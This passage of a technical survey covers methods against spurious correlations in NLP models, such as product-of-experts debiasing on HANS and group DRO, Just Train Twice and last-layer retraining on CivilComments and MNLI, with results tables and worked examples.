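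Ordinary fine-tuning did little better than guessing once the correlation was gone. The penalty on parameters recovered most of the loss and lowered scores by less than two points on texts like those in training. Freezing the network was less attractive because it also prevented the model from learning useful things about the task. The researchers also retrained only the output layer of the fine-tuned network on unfiltered data. This reached 88.9% on Amazon and 78.0% on Jigsaw, below the penalty on parameters, even though the correlation did not hold in the unfiltered data. This fits their explanation that the damage is in the word vectors and that a new output layer can repair only part of it.

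These gains are far larger than those from masking, but the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Chew and colleagues measured accuracy only for planted correlations that held in every training example and involved very common words, whereas Tianlu Wang and colleagues studied weaker correlations that occur naturally in reviews. For words that had the expected label in 80% or 90% of cases, Chew and colleagues checked that the vectors still drifted, but did not report whether limiting the drift improved accuracy. For "spielberg", they showed how its neighbours changed but gave no mitigation result. The approach also depends on the pretrained model being a safe starting point, because if pretraining has already placed the name of a group close to insults, a penalty on change will help to keep it there.

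## Training against a bias-only model in natural language inference

Masking only works for shortcuts that consist of particular words. A model trained for NLI can also learn that a hypothesis is probably entailed if it repeats the premise's words. No single word carries that correlation, and hiding all the shared words would leave hardly anything to judge. NLI researchers therefore change the training rather than the texts. They first train a bias-only model, a deliberately limited classifier that can predict the label only from spurious features. They then train the main model together with it, so that the main model benefits little from learning the same features.

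### Three heuristics that confuse overlap with entailment

Most of these methods are designed to improve performance on HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) presented in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. HANS tests for three rules of thumb that a model could learn from MNLI. The last two columns show how many MNLI training pairs support and contradict each rule.

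| Heuristic | A premise entails any... | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | sentence built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

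Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. Lexical overlap gives the right answer for 89% of the MNLI pairs it applies to, so ordinary training rewards it. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning an extra rule about negation and still use the heuristic for everything else.

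For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, because a model might otherwise reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" for being absurd. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, split evenly across the pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

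BERT scored 84% on MNLI after fine-tuning. On HANS it labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly but did far worse than chance on the non-entailed pairs. It never recognised the lack of entailment in pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did better on clauses starting with "if" and similar words, recognising 49% of them as not entailed. People also find HANS harder than MNLI: crowd workers got 76% right, and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so the heuristics don't explain their errors.

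BERT can tell subjects from objects in other tests, so McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the model. When they added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS, but the improvement did not always extend to templates left out of training. After training on passive sentences that were all non-entailed, BERT got every entailed passive sentence wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut linking passives to non-entailment. Adding such examples also requires knowing what the test will look like, while a bias-only model requires only a description of the shortcut.

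### Multiplying two predictions

Three groups developed almost the same method at about the same time: Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. It uses a product of experts, an older technique for combining models by multiplying their probabilities. He and colleagues describe the same calculation as residual fitting, because the main model learns what the bias-only model leaves unexplained. The procedure has four steps:

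1. Train the bias-only model on the spurious features, for example the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.
2. For each training example, multiply the bias-only model's probability for each label by the main model's, and rescale the products to add up to 1.
3. Compute the loss from these combined probabilities, but use it to adjust only the main model.
4. Discard the bias-only model, and use the main model alone on new texts.

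Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models at the same time instead of one after the other. If the bias-only model gives label k the probability b_k, and the main model gives it m_k, then

combined probability of label k = (b_k × m_k) / (the sum of b_j × m_j over all labels j)

Suppose that every word of a hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The bias-only model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The main model's probabilities are still close to even, at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015, and dividing by their sum gives combined probabilities of 0.923, 0.038 and 0.038. The table shows the resulting loss for two possible correct labels. It also shows how strongly training pushes up the main model's score for the correct label, which is 1 minus that label's combined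 probability.

| Correct label | Loss, main model alone | Loss, product | Push, main model alone | Push, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Neutral | 1.20 | 3.26 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

In ordinary training, the main model learns nearly as much from the example that fits the heuristic as from the one that contradicts it. With the product, the counterexample has about twelve times as much influence as the example that fits. Learning the shortcut also doesn't help the main model reduce the combined loss. If 90% of high-overlap pairs are entailments and the bias-only model already predicts this, a main model whose only input was the overlap would minimise the combined loss by giving all three labels the same probability.

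Clark and colleagues derive the product from Bayes' rule. They divide the information in a text into its spurious features and everything else, and assume that the two parts are independent once one knows the label. Then

P(label | text) is proportional to P(label | everything else) × P(label | spurious features) / P(label)

When all labels are equally common, P(label) makes no difference. The bias-only model estimates the middle term, which leaves the main model to estimate the label from everything else.

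The independence assumption often fails, and Clark and colleagues built an example to show the consequences. They put a token at the start of each MNLI hypothesis that usually matched the label, and another at the end that marked whether the first was informative or random. The bias-only model saw only the first token. When the last token marked the first as random, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution. It kept overcorrecting after they removed the bias-only model, giving the label indicated by the first token a probability of 22.5%, below the neutral 33%. On test data with random tokens, accuracy was 63.2% after ordinary training, 71.9% after training with the product and 78.9% after training only on random tokens.

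Their remedy lets the main model adjust the bias-only model's influence on each example. The main model computes a number g from the text, and b_k is raised to the power g before multiplying. In the experiment, g fell to almost zero when the first token was random, and accuracy rose to 75.8%. On some other datasets, however, the main model set g close to zero for every example and learned the shortcut again. An added penalty prevented this, but the researchers chose its strength using the test data, so the scores with the penalty are somewhat optimistic.

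On HANS, simpler methods did better. Clark and colleagues also tried multiplying each example's ordinary loss by 1 − b, where b is the probability the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used (1 − b)² and called the result debiased focal loss. In the example above, the squared weight is 0.01 for the entailed pair and about 0.90 for the counterexample. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent.

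| Study | Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| | Product | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| | Product with learned trust | 84.3 | 64.0 |
| | Weight 1 − b | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.9 |
| | Product | 84.2 | 66.3 |
| | Weight (1 − b)² | 84.0 | 69.3 |

Weighting only works if the bias-only model does much better on some examples than on others. Clark and colleagues inserted a token that almost always ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so all the weights were similar. On data without the correlation, accuracy was 70.4% with weighting and 77.3% with the product. Researchers later applied the same product to reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training.

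### How much the bias-only model has to capture

Training a model against one shortcut doesn't protect it against others. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against a bias-only model that saw only the hypothesis. Accuracy on "Hard" MNLI examples, those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, rose from 77.6% to 79.2%, but accuracy on HANS fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. A bias-only model with features for word overlap helped a lot on HANS and hardly at all on the Hard examples. Multiplying the predictions of both bias-only models with BERT's during training gave 78.6% on the Hard examples and 68.0% on HANS.

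He and colleagues compared three bias-only models that differed in how precisely they captured overlap. One used only the hypothesis, and another used the words of both sentences without their order. The third used hand-made features, such as which words the sentences shared, how much they overlapped and whether "not" occurred. The table gives MNLI accuracy, the F1 score for recognising non-entailment on each of the three parts of HANS, and, in the last column, the average of those F1 scores.

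| Bias-only model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 48.1 |
| Words without order | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Hand-made features | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 57.7 |

Slides from a 2022 talk by He, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, report that the average in the same experiment rose from 36.4 to 57.7. The averages for the three debiased models match the paper's, but the 36.4 for ordinary training doesn't, and the slides don't explain the difference. In both sources, training against the bias-only model designed most specifically to capture overlap produced the largest average gain and the largest drop in MNLI accuracy. However, the hypothesis-only version scored higher on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

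That result is odd, because a model that never sees the premise can't measure overlap, and Karimi Mahabadi et al. found no benefit on HANS from the same kind of bias-only model. Some of the gain in the table might have come from longer training alone. He et al. trained BERT for four passes through the data in the ordinary way but for eight with the product, which learned more slowly. According to He's slides, ordinary training keeps improving accuracy on HANS after accuracy on MNLI has levelled off, because the rare counterexamples take longer to learn.

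The drop in MNLI accuracy also depends on the main model. With the hand-made features, BERT lost 2.8 points, but an older model that ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 58.8%. Most of what such a model can learn is word overlap, so it has few other features to use. Even a strong main model needs some counterexamples to the bias. If the bias-only model predicts every training label perfectly, the combined loss is zero whatever the main model predicts, so the main model learns nothing.

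### Weak models in place of known biases

All of these methods require someone to have noticed the shortcut. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, remove that requirement by using a small model as the bias-only model. They give it the whole text and rely on its limited capacity, because they observed that small models mainly learn a dataset's biases. Utama and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, use a model as large as BERT but train it on only a small part of the data, so it learns little beyond the easiest patterns. Both groups then train the main model against the weak one as before.

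The drawback is that easy patterns aren't necessarily spurious. A weak sentiment classifier would learn to associate both "masterpiece" and "Spielberg" with praise, though only "masterpiece" expresses it, and training against that classifier discourages the main model from using either word. He et al. raise a similar concern about their bias-only model that sees words without order, since the words carry some of a sentence's meaning.

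Fei Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing*, apply the idea inside the network as well as to its predictions. They build on a method by Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), whose bias-only model consists of the main model's lower layers and a separate output layer. Anything spurious in the shared layers reaches both models, and the product of their predictions corrects only the final probabilities. Fei Wang and colleagues argue that too little of this correction reaches the attention weights.

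Their method therefore gives the two models separate attention weights in certain layers and combines these during training:

combined attention = 0.9 × main attention + 0.1 × biased attention

Suppose the training data favour a combined attention weight of 0.30 on a word that occurs in both sentences, while the biased model gives it 0.60. The main model's weight then needs to be only 0.27, since 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.60 is about 0.30. Excess attention in the biased model therefore reduces the main model's attention to the same word. The method averages the weights instead of multiplying them because small changes in near-zero weights can change a product drastically, which made training fail. At test time, the method uses only the main model's attention.

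The researchers tested BERT on three tasks. Besides NLI, they used FEVER, where a model judges whether evidence supports a claim, and a set of question pairs, where it judges whether the two questions are duplicates. FEVER-Symmetric pairs each claim with both supporting and refuting evidence, so a model can't infer the label from the claim alone. PAWS contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The next table gives accuracy in per cent for the first two tasks. Fei Wang and colleagues collected the comparison scores, mostly from earlier papers.

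| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 60.2 | 87.0 | 57.7 |
| Small model as bias-only model (Sanh and colleagues) | 81.4 | 68.8 | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Briefly trained model (Utama and colleagues) | 82.3 | 69.7 | – | – |
| Shared lower layers (Ghaddar and colleagues) | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 |
| Attention debiasing (Fei Wang and colleagues) | 79.6 | 73.1 | 79.2 | 68.7 |
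| The same, keeping the biased model at test time | 83.6 | 64.8 | 84.3 | 55.3 |

Attention debiasing raised accuracy by 12.9 points on HANS and by 11.0 points on FEVER-Symmetric. On PAWS, the F1 score rose by 2.7 points, from 44.0 to 46.7, with a standard deviation of 1.7 over five runs. Ordinary BERT gave slightly more attention to each word found in both PAWS questions than to each word found in only one, and the debiased model did the reverse, as intended.

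These gains came with large losses on data like the training data: 5.2 points on MNLI, 7.8 on FEVER and 3.9 F1 points on the question pairs. Attention debiasing scored 1.9 points higher than the method of Ghaddar and colleagues on HANS, but 3.6 points lower on MNLI. Fei Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the biased model's predictions in the product at test time when in-distribution accuracy matters more. As the last row shows, doing so loses most of the gain on HANS and lowers accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric below that of ordinary BERT.

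A better pretrained model may help as much as a debiasing method. In He's slides, BERT-large scored 74.1% on HANS and RoBERTa-large scored 77.1% with ordinary but longer fine-tuning. These models also needed counterexamples in their training data. Accuracy on HANS dropped when the researchers removed the high-overlap, non-entailed pairs from MNLI, while removing the same number of random pairs did little harm.

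### Random seeds and lost accuracy

BERT's performance on HANS depends heavily on chance, which is one reason to treat all these scores with caution. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS ranged from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and from 0% to 66% on pairs that swap subject and object.

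*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' later analysis of the same 100 models. The models that did well on lexical overlap and those that did badly lay in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. Small random differences early in training could plausibly determine which basin a model ends up in, and its loss on MNLI would not show which one.

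Non-entailed lexical overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS. A difference of 50 points on them changes the overall score by about eight points, more than the 5.5 points Clark and colleagues gained with the product. They noticed the high variance and suspected that the product might add to it. The baseline of He and colleagues also looks unlucky. An F1 score of 7.8 on lexical overlap means that BERT recognised only about 4% of the non-entailed pairs, slightly less than in the worst of the 100 runs, which averaged 28%. A more typical baseline would have made the improvement look smaller.

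Repeated runs partly address this objection. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged four runs and found standard deviations of 1.9 points for ordinary training, 0.6 for product of experts and 0.2 for debiased focal loss. Their gains of 4.4 and 7.4 points are much larger than these deviations. Fei Wang and colleagues averaged five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on HANS. Training against a bias-only model therefore seems to help on HANS, but differences of one or two points between methods are too small to rank them. A 2026 study has since compared several of these methods with ones that use group labels.

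A model that gives up shortcuts will probably lose some in-distribution accuracy, because the shortcuts help there. Clark and colleagues add that the main model learns very little from examples that the bias-only model already gets right, which effectively shrinks the training set. An ideal method would make the main model solve those examples without the shortcuts, but multiplying the two models' predictions lets it neglect them.

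Fei Wang and colleagues reply that generalisation matters more because in practice a system meets far more varied inputs than its training data contain. That is reasonable for an application where the shortcut often fails, but few real applications resemble HANS, which consists entirely of high-overlap pairs, half of them non-entailed. The loss of MNLI accuracy also varies between methods. Confidence regularisation, another method by Utama and colleagues, first trains a teacher model in the ordinary way. It then makes the teacher's predictions less confident where a bias-only model is confident, and trains a new model to imitate them. This kept MNLI accuracy at 84.3% and reached 69.1% on HANS, so when the bias is known, most of the benefit is available with little loss of MNLI accuracy.

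### What debiased models still represent

A model that does better on HANS might no longer represent word overlap, or it might still represent it but use it differently. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested this in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, using the vector that a fine-tuned BERT computes for the sentence pair. A second probe predicted whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and a third predicted whether it contains a negative word.

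Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how easily a probe can extract a property, because a probe can become accurate through long training on many examples. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore measured how many bits it takes to send the correct answers to someone who has the vectors and a probe that learns as the answers arrive. Sending 1,000 yes-or-no answers, half of them "yes", takes 1,000 bits without the probe. If the probe reduces this to 250, the compression is 1,000 / 250 = 4. Higher compression means the property is easier to extract.

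The table shows results for models trained on MNLI, averaged over five runs. Each HANS column gives accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for that column's heuristic.

| Model | Compression, overlap | HANS, overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT, no fine-tuning | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product, bias-only model with overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
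| Debiased focal loss, same bias-only model | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, small model as bias-only model | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract, and debiasing made it even easier. Strengthening the debiasing by raising the exponent in debiased focal loss had the same effect. The correlation between robustness and compression was between 0.29 and 0.76 for six of the seven combinations of dataset and bias, and −0.26 for negation in MNLI. But each correlation was computed from only six to eight models, and a few debiased models trained on SNLI showed no increase in compression.

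One possible explanation is that the main model has to keep track of the bias to correct for it, much as Clark and colleagues' model learned to cancel the bias-only model's predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that extractable bias is not necessarily harmful. A model that no longer equates overlap with entailment still has to represent which words the two sentences share and how their order differs. In support of this view, Joshi and colleagues found that erasing overlap from a model's vectors sharply reduced accuracy. The risk is greater when somebody reuses the vectors for another purpose. A new output layer trained on data with the old correlation could pick up the overlap at least as easily as before, because the debiasing changed how the model used that information without removing it.

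## Raising accuracy on the worst-served groups in toxic comment detection

In toxic comment detection, unlike in HANS with its artificial sentences that few users would send to a model, shortcuts cause errors on ordinary comments about particular groups of people, so researchers judge a classifier by its worst-group accuracy. Several methods aim to raise it directly, and they differ mainly in how many examples need group labels.

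### Sixteen groups of comments

CivilComments is a collection of about 450,000 comments on online articles. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prepared the version that most studies use, as part of *WILDS*, a set of benchmarks that test models on data unlike their training data. At least ten crowd workers judged each comment toxic or non-toxic. Workers also marked which of eight identities it mentioned: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, another religion, Black or White. Each identity gives two groups, the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention it, which makes 16 overlapping groups.

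According to Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 16.4% of the training comments that mention any of these identities are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. A mention is therefore only a weak hint, since five out of six such comments are harmless. Even so, Koh and colleagues found that ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, got similar results with BERT (92.6% and 57.4%) and reported the accuracy for each group, in per cent:

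| Identity mentioned | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 57.4 | 96.3 |
| Muslim | 62.1 | 89.4 |
| Other religion | 62.9 | 93.4 |
| Female | 64.7 | 94.7 |
| Male | 66.6 | 93.0 |
| White | 68.6 | 84.7 |
| LGBTQ | 72.1 | 82.2 |
| Black | 74.6 | 74.6 |

BERT is least accurate on toxic comments, although the usual concern about such classifiers is that they flag harmless comments for mentioning an identity. BERT did flag a quarter of the harmless comments that mention Black people, but fewer than 4% of those that mention Christians. For identities where it flagged more harmless comments, it also tended to catch more toxic ones, as if it had learned a different default label for each identity. In addition, only 11.3% of training comments are toxic, so ordinary training favours "non-toxic" in doubtful cases.

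Toxic comments that mention Christians make up about 0.9% of the training data. The next table shows BERT's results scaled to 10,000 comments in the same proportions, alongside those of a classifier that always predicts "non-toxic".

| Group | Comments | Correct, BERT | Correct, always "non-toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, mentions Christians | 90 | 52 (57.4%) | 0 (0%) |
| All other comments | 9,910 | 9,208 (92.9%) | 8,870 (89.5%) |
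| Total | 10,000 | 9,260 (92.6%) | 8,870 (88.7%) |

Classifying every comment in the worst group correctly would raise BERT's overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, so anyone who looks only at average accuracy has little reason to improve results for that group.

Most of these studies also test their methods on MNLI. They divide its examples into six groups, according to which of the three labels an example has and whether its hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". This table combines the group sizes from Idrissi and colleagues with the accuracy Liu and colleagues report for BERT, again after ordinary training.

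| Label | Negation word | Training examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | yes | 11,158 | 94.5 |
| Contradiction | no | 57,498 | 77.0 |
| Entailment | yes | 1,521 | 80.4 |
| Entailment | no | 67,376 | 86.1 |
| Neutral | yes | 1,992 | 67.9 |
| Neutral | no | 66,630 | 81.8 |

The two datasets pose different problems. The three MNLI labels are equally common, so the low score on neutral pairs with a negation word can't be due to a label being rare. A model also can't simply ignore negation, as it can the mention of an identity.

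### Minimising the largest group loss

In ordinary training, a group with 1% of the examples has about 1% of the influence on the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues mentioned in the first section, replaces the average with

worst-group loss = the largest value, over all groups g, of (1/n_g) × the sum of the losses on the n_g examples in group g

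Training only on whichever group is currently worst tends to be unstable, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight q_g, with all weights adding up to 1, and repeat three steps:

1. Compute the current loss on examples from the groups.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
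3. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted loss, the sum of q_g × loss_g.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1. One update changes the weights to 0.475 and 0.525. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.73 after ten updates and 0.95 after 30. In practice, its loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights stop shifting once the two losses are equal.

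Group DRO fails once the network fits all its training data. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI until it stopped improving, it got at least 99% of the training examples right in every group, with either objective. Worst-group test accuracy was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with group DRO.

When training stops early, the network still gets some training examples wrong, and ordinary training and group DRO differ in which ones. Ordinary training got 91.5% of all training examples right but only 78.6% in the worst group. Group DRO got 86.1% right overall and 83.3% in the worst group. On the test data, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. A strong penalty on large network weights worked just as well as early stopping on image tasks, but it did not help BERT.

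Small groups are easier to memorise than large ones, so their training loss is a less reliable guide to their test loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This makes the losses of smaller groups count more. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on photographs of birds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

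Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so researchers have to simplify the groups in CivilComments. Koh and colleagues used four groups, defined by toxicity and whether the comment mentions Black people, while Liu and colleagues used toxicity and whether it mentions any identity. Worst-group accuracy over the original 16 groups was almost the same, at 70.0% and 69.9%, so the method still worked with training groups that only roughly matched the test groups.

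### Repeating the first model's mistakes

Somebody has to mark the group of every training example before group DRO can run. Liu and colleagues avoid this with Just Train Twice (JTT), which has two stages:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a short time, one or two passes through the data for text, and list the training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Train a second model on all the examples, but repeat each listed example λ times, with λ between four and six for text.

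Like the briefly trained bias-only models in the previous section, the first model should fail mostly where the easiest patterns mislead.

On CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3%, nearly as high as group DRO. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, about half of group DRO's gain. The lists of the first model's mistakes help explain the difference. The CivilComments list contained 96.9% of the toxic comments that mention Christians. All eight toxic groups were about 8.5 times as common on the list as in the training data, while harmless comments that mention an identity hardly appeared. If the list had contained only toxic comments, they would have been 8.8 times as common. The first model must therefore have called almost everything non-toxic, and the second stage amounted to repeating the toxic comments. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels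 works about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

The reported figures imply that the first model got about 30% of the MNLI training examples wrong. Neutral pairs with a negation word made up only 2.2% of its mistakes, compared with 1.0% of the training data. So most of the extra weight went to pairs that were difficult for other reasons, and average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%.

### Retraining only the last layer

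Both methods train the whole network with a new objective or new weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, keep the network from ordinary training and replace only its output layer. They call this Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Fine-tune BERT on the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels, and draw the same number from each group. The smallest MNLI group has 613 held-out examples, so each draw contains 3,678.
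3. Compute BERT's vector for each of these examples without changing BERT, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the vector. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to zero.
4. Repeat the draw and the regression ten times, and average the resulting weights.

The table compares the three methods, with results in per cent. Liu and colleagues reported the first three rows, taking the group DRO result on MNLI from Sagawa and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues reported the last row. Their own ordinarily trained models had a worst-group accuracy of 55.6% on CivilComments and 65.9% on MNLI.

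| Training | Examples with group labels | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | validation | 92.6 | 57.4 | 82.4 | 67.9 |
| JTT | validation | 91.1 | 69.3 | 78.6 | 72.6 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 88.9 | 69.9 | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| DFR | validation | 87.2 | 70.1 | 82.1 | 74.7 |

The validation set is a smaller labelled set that researchers use to choose settings such as how long to train. DFR also uses it to fit the new output layer.

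A new output layer can only reweight features that are already in the vectors. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that ordinary training learns the genuine features, but that the original output layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones. As evidence, they trained a network on photographs in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the backgrounds varied, but 94% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background, so the network had learned to recognise the birds. Conversely, Mendelson and Belinkov found that the vectors of debiased models still contained the spurious features.

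For text, the MNLI result is better evidence of good features than the CivilComments result. Fitting a regression to equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments makes it predict "toxic" more often, which would raise accuracy on the toxic groups even if the features were mediocre. Average accuracy on CivilComments fell by almost five points, as expected from such a shift. MNLI's labels were balanced from the start, yet its worst-group accuracy rose by 8.8 points and its average accuracy fell by only 0.7.

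DFR still scored three points below group DRO on MNLI. Either training the whole network with group labels yields somewhat better features, or a few thousand examples are too few to weight the existing features well. On the bird photographs, DFR reached 92.9% with a pretrained network and 53.9% with one trained from scratch, so some of the features it relies on may come from pretraining rather than the task. In the experiment by Chew and colleagues, where the planted correlation held in every training example, a new output layer repaired most but not all of the damage.

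The balanced examples should also be new to the network. Reusing training examples for the regression gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on photographs of faces, compared with 88.3% for held-out examples. A network that has memorised the exceptions in its training data already classifies them correctly, so the regression can't use them to determine which features are reliable. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, therefore trains the network on one part of the training data and the output layer on the other. This method compared well with both group DRO and JTT.

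### Balancing the groups by hand

The simplest way to use group labels is to balance the groups and then train as usual. Idrissi and colleagues tested two methods, subsampling and reweighting. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often. They also tried both methods using only the class labels. For a fair comparison, they tested 50 random combinations of settings for every method and ran each combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations.

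| Training | Group labels in training | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 |
| JTT | no | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 |
| Labels subsampled | no | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 64.9 ± 1.4 |
| Labels reweighted | no | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 1.9 |
| Groups subsampled | yes | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 68.9 ± 0.8 |
| Groups reweighted | yes | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 1.0 |
| Group DRO | yes | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 |

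On CivilComments, balancing the groups did at least as well as group DRO. Reweighting the two labels did as well as JTT, which is consistent with the examples in JTT's list of mistakes. The gain that Liu and colleagues had found for JTT on MNLI disappeared in this comparison.

Group DRO stayed more than eight points ahead on MNLI. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that reweighting failed there, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Only 7% of the MNLI hypotheses contain one of the four negation words, so a model can't rely on them for most examples and has to learn much else from the data. Subsampling to the smallest group leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 training examples. Reweighting keeps them all, but shows each entailed pair with a negation word about 23 times per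 pass, and the network soon memorises those pairs. Group DRO can shift weight to other groups as soon as a small group's loss has fallen.

Where subsampling does work, it also makes each pass through the data faster. Across these two datasets and two image datasets, the median pass took 5 minutes with subsampled groups and 39 minutes with group DRO. Subsampling also depends much less on regularisation. With weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampled groups, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for reweighted groups. A network that fits every example perfectly reaches much the same solution however the examples are weighted, but removing examples changes what it has to fit.

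### Small gains from newer methods

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, combine the worst-group loss with a penalty on how the output layer uses the vectors. Their method, SCER, computes the average vector of each group. Harmless comments that mention an identity and harmless comments that don't should differ only in spurious features, so the difference between their averages gives a spurious direction. The difference between toxic and harmless comments that both mention an identity gives a genuine direction. SCER averages such differences over all labels and identities and minimises

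total loss = worst-group loss + λ_s × S − λ_g × G

S is how closely the output layer's weights line up with the spurious direction, multiplied by the size of that difference. G is the same measure for the genuine direction. In the paper's theoretical model, the worst group's error rate is normally Φ(S/2 − G/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If G is 3, lowering S from 1 to 0.2 cuts the error rate from 16% to 8%.

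The printed definition takes the absolute value of each feature's difference, which loses the signs. If two groups differ by +1 on one feature and −1 on another, a classifier with weights of +1 and −1 on these features relies fully on the difference, but its alignment with the absolute values is zero. Anyone who reimplements the method should check how the released code handles the signs.

The next table shows part of Park and colleagues' comparison, in per cent. ReSample draws examples from rare categories more often, and LISA trains on blends of examples from different groups.

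| Training | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
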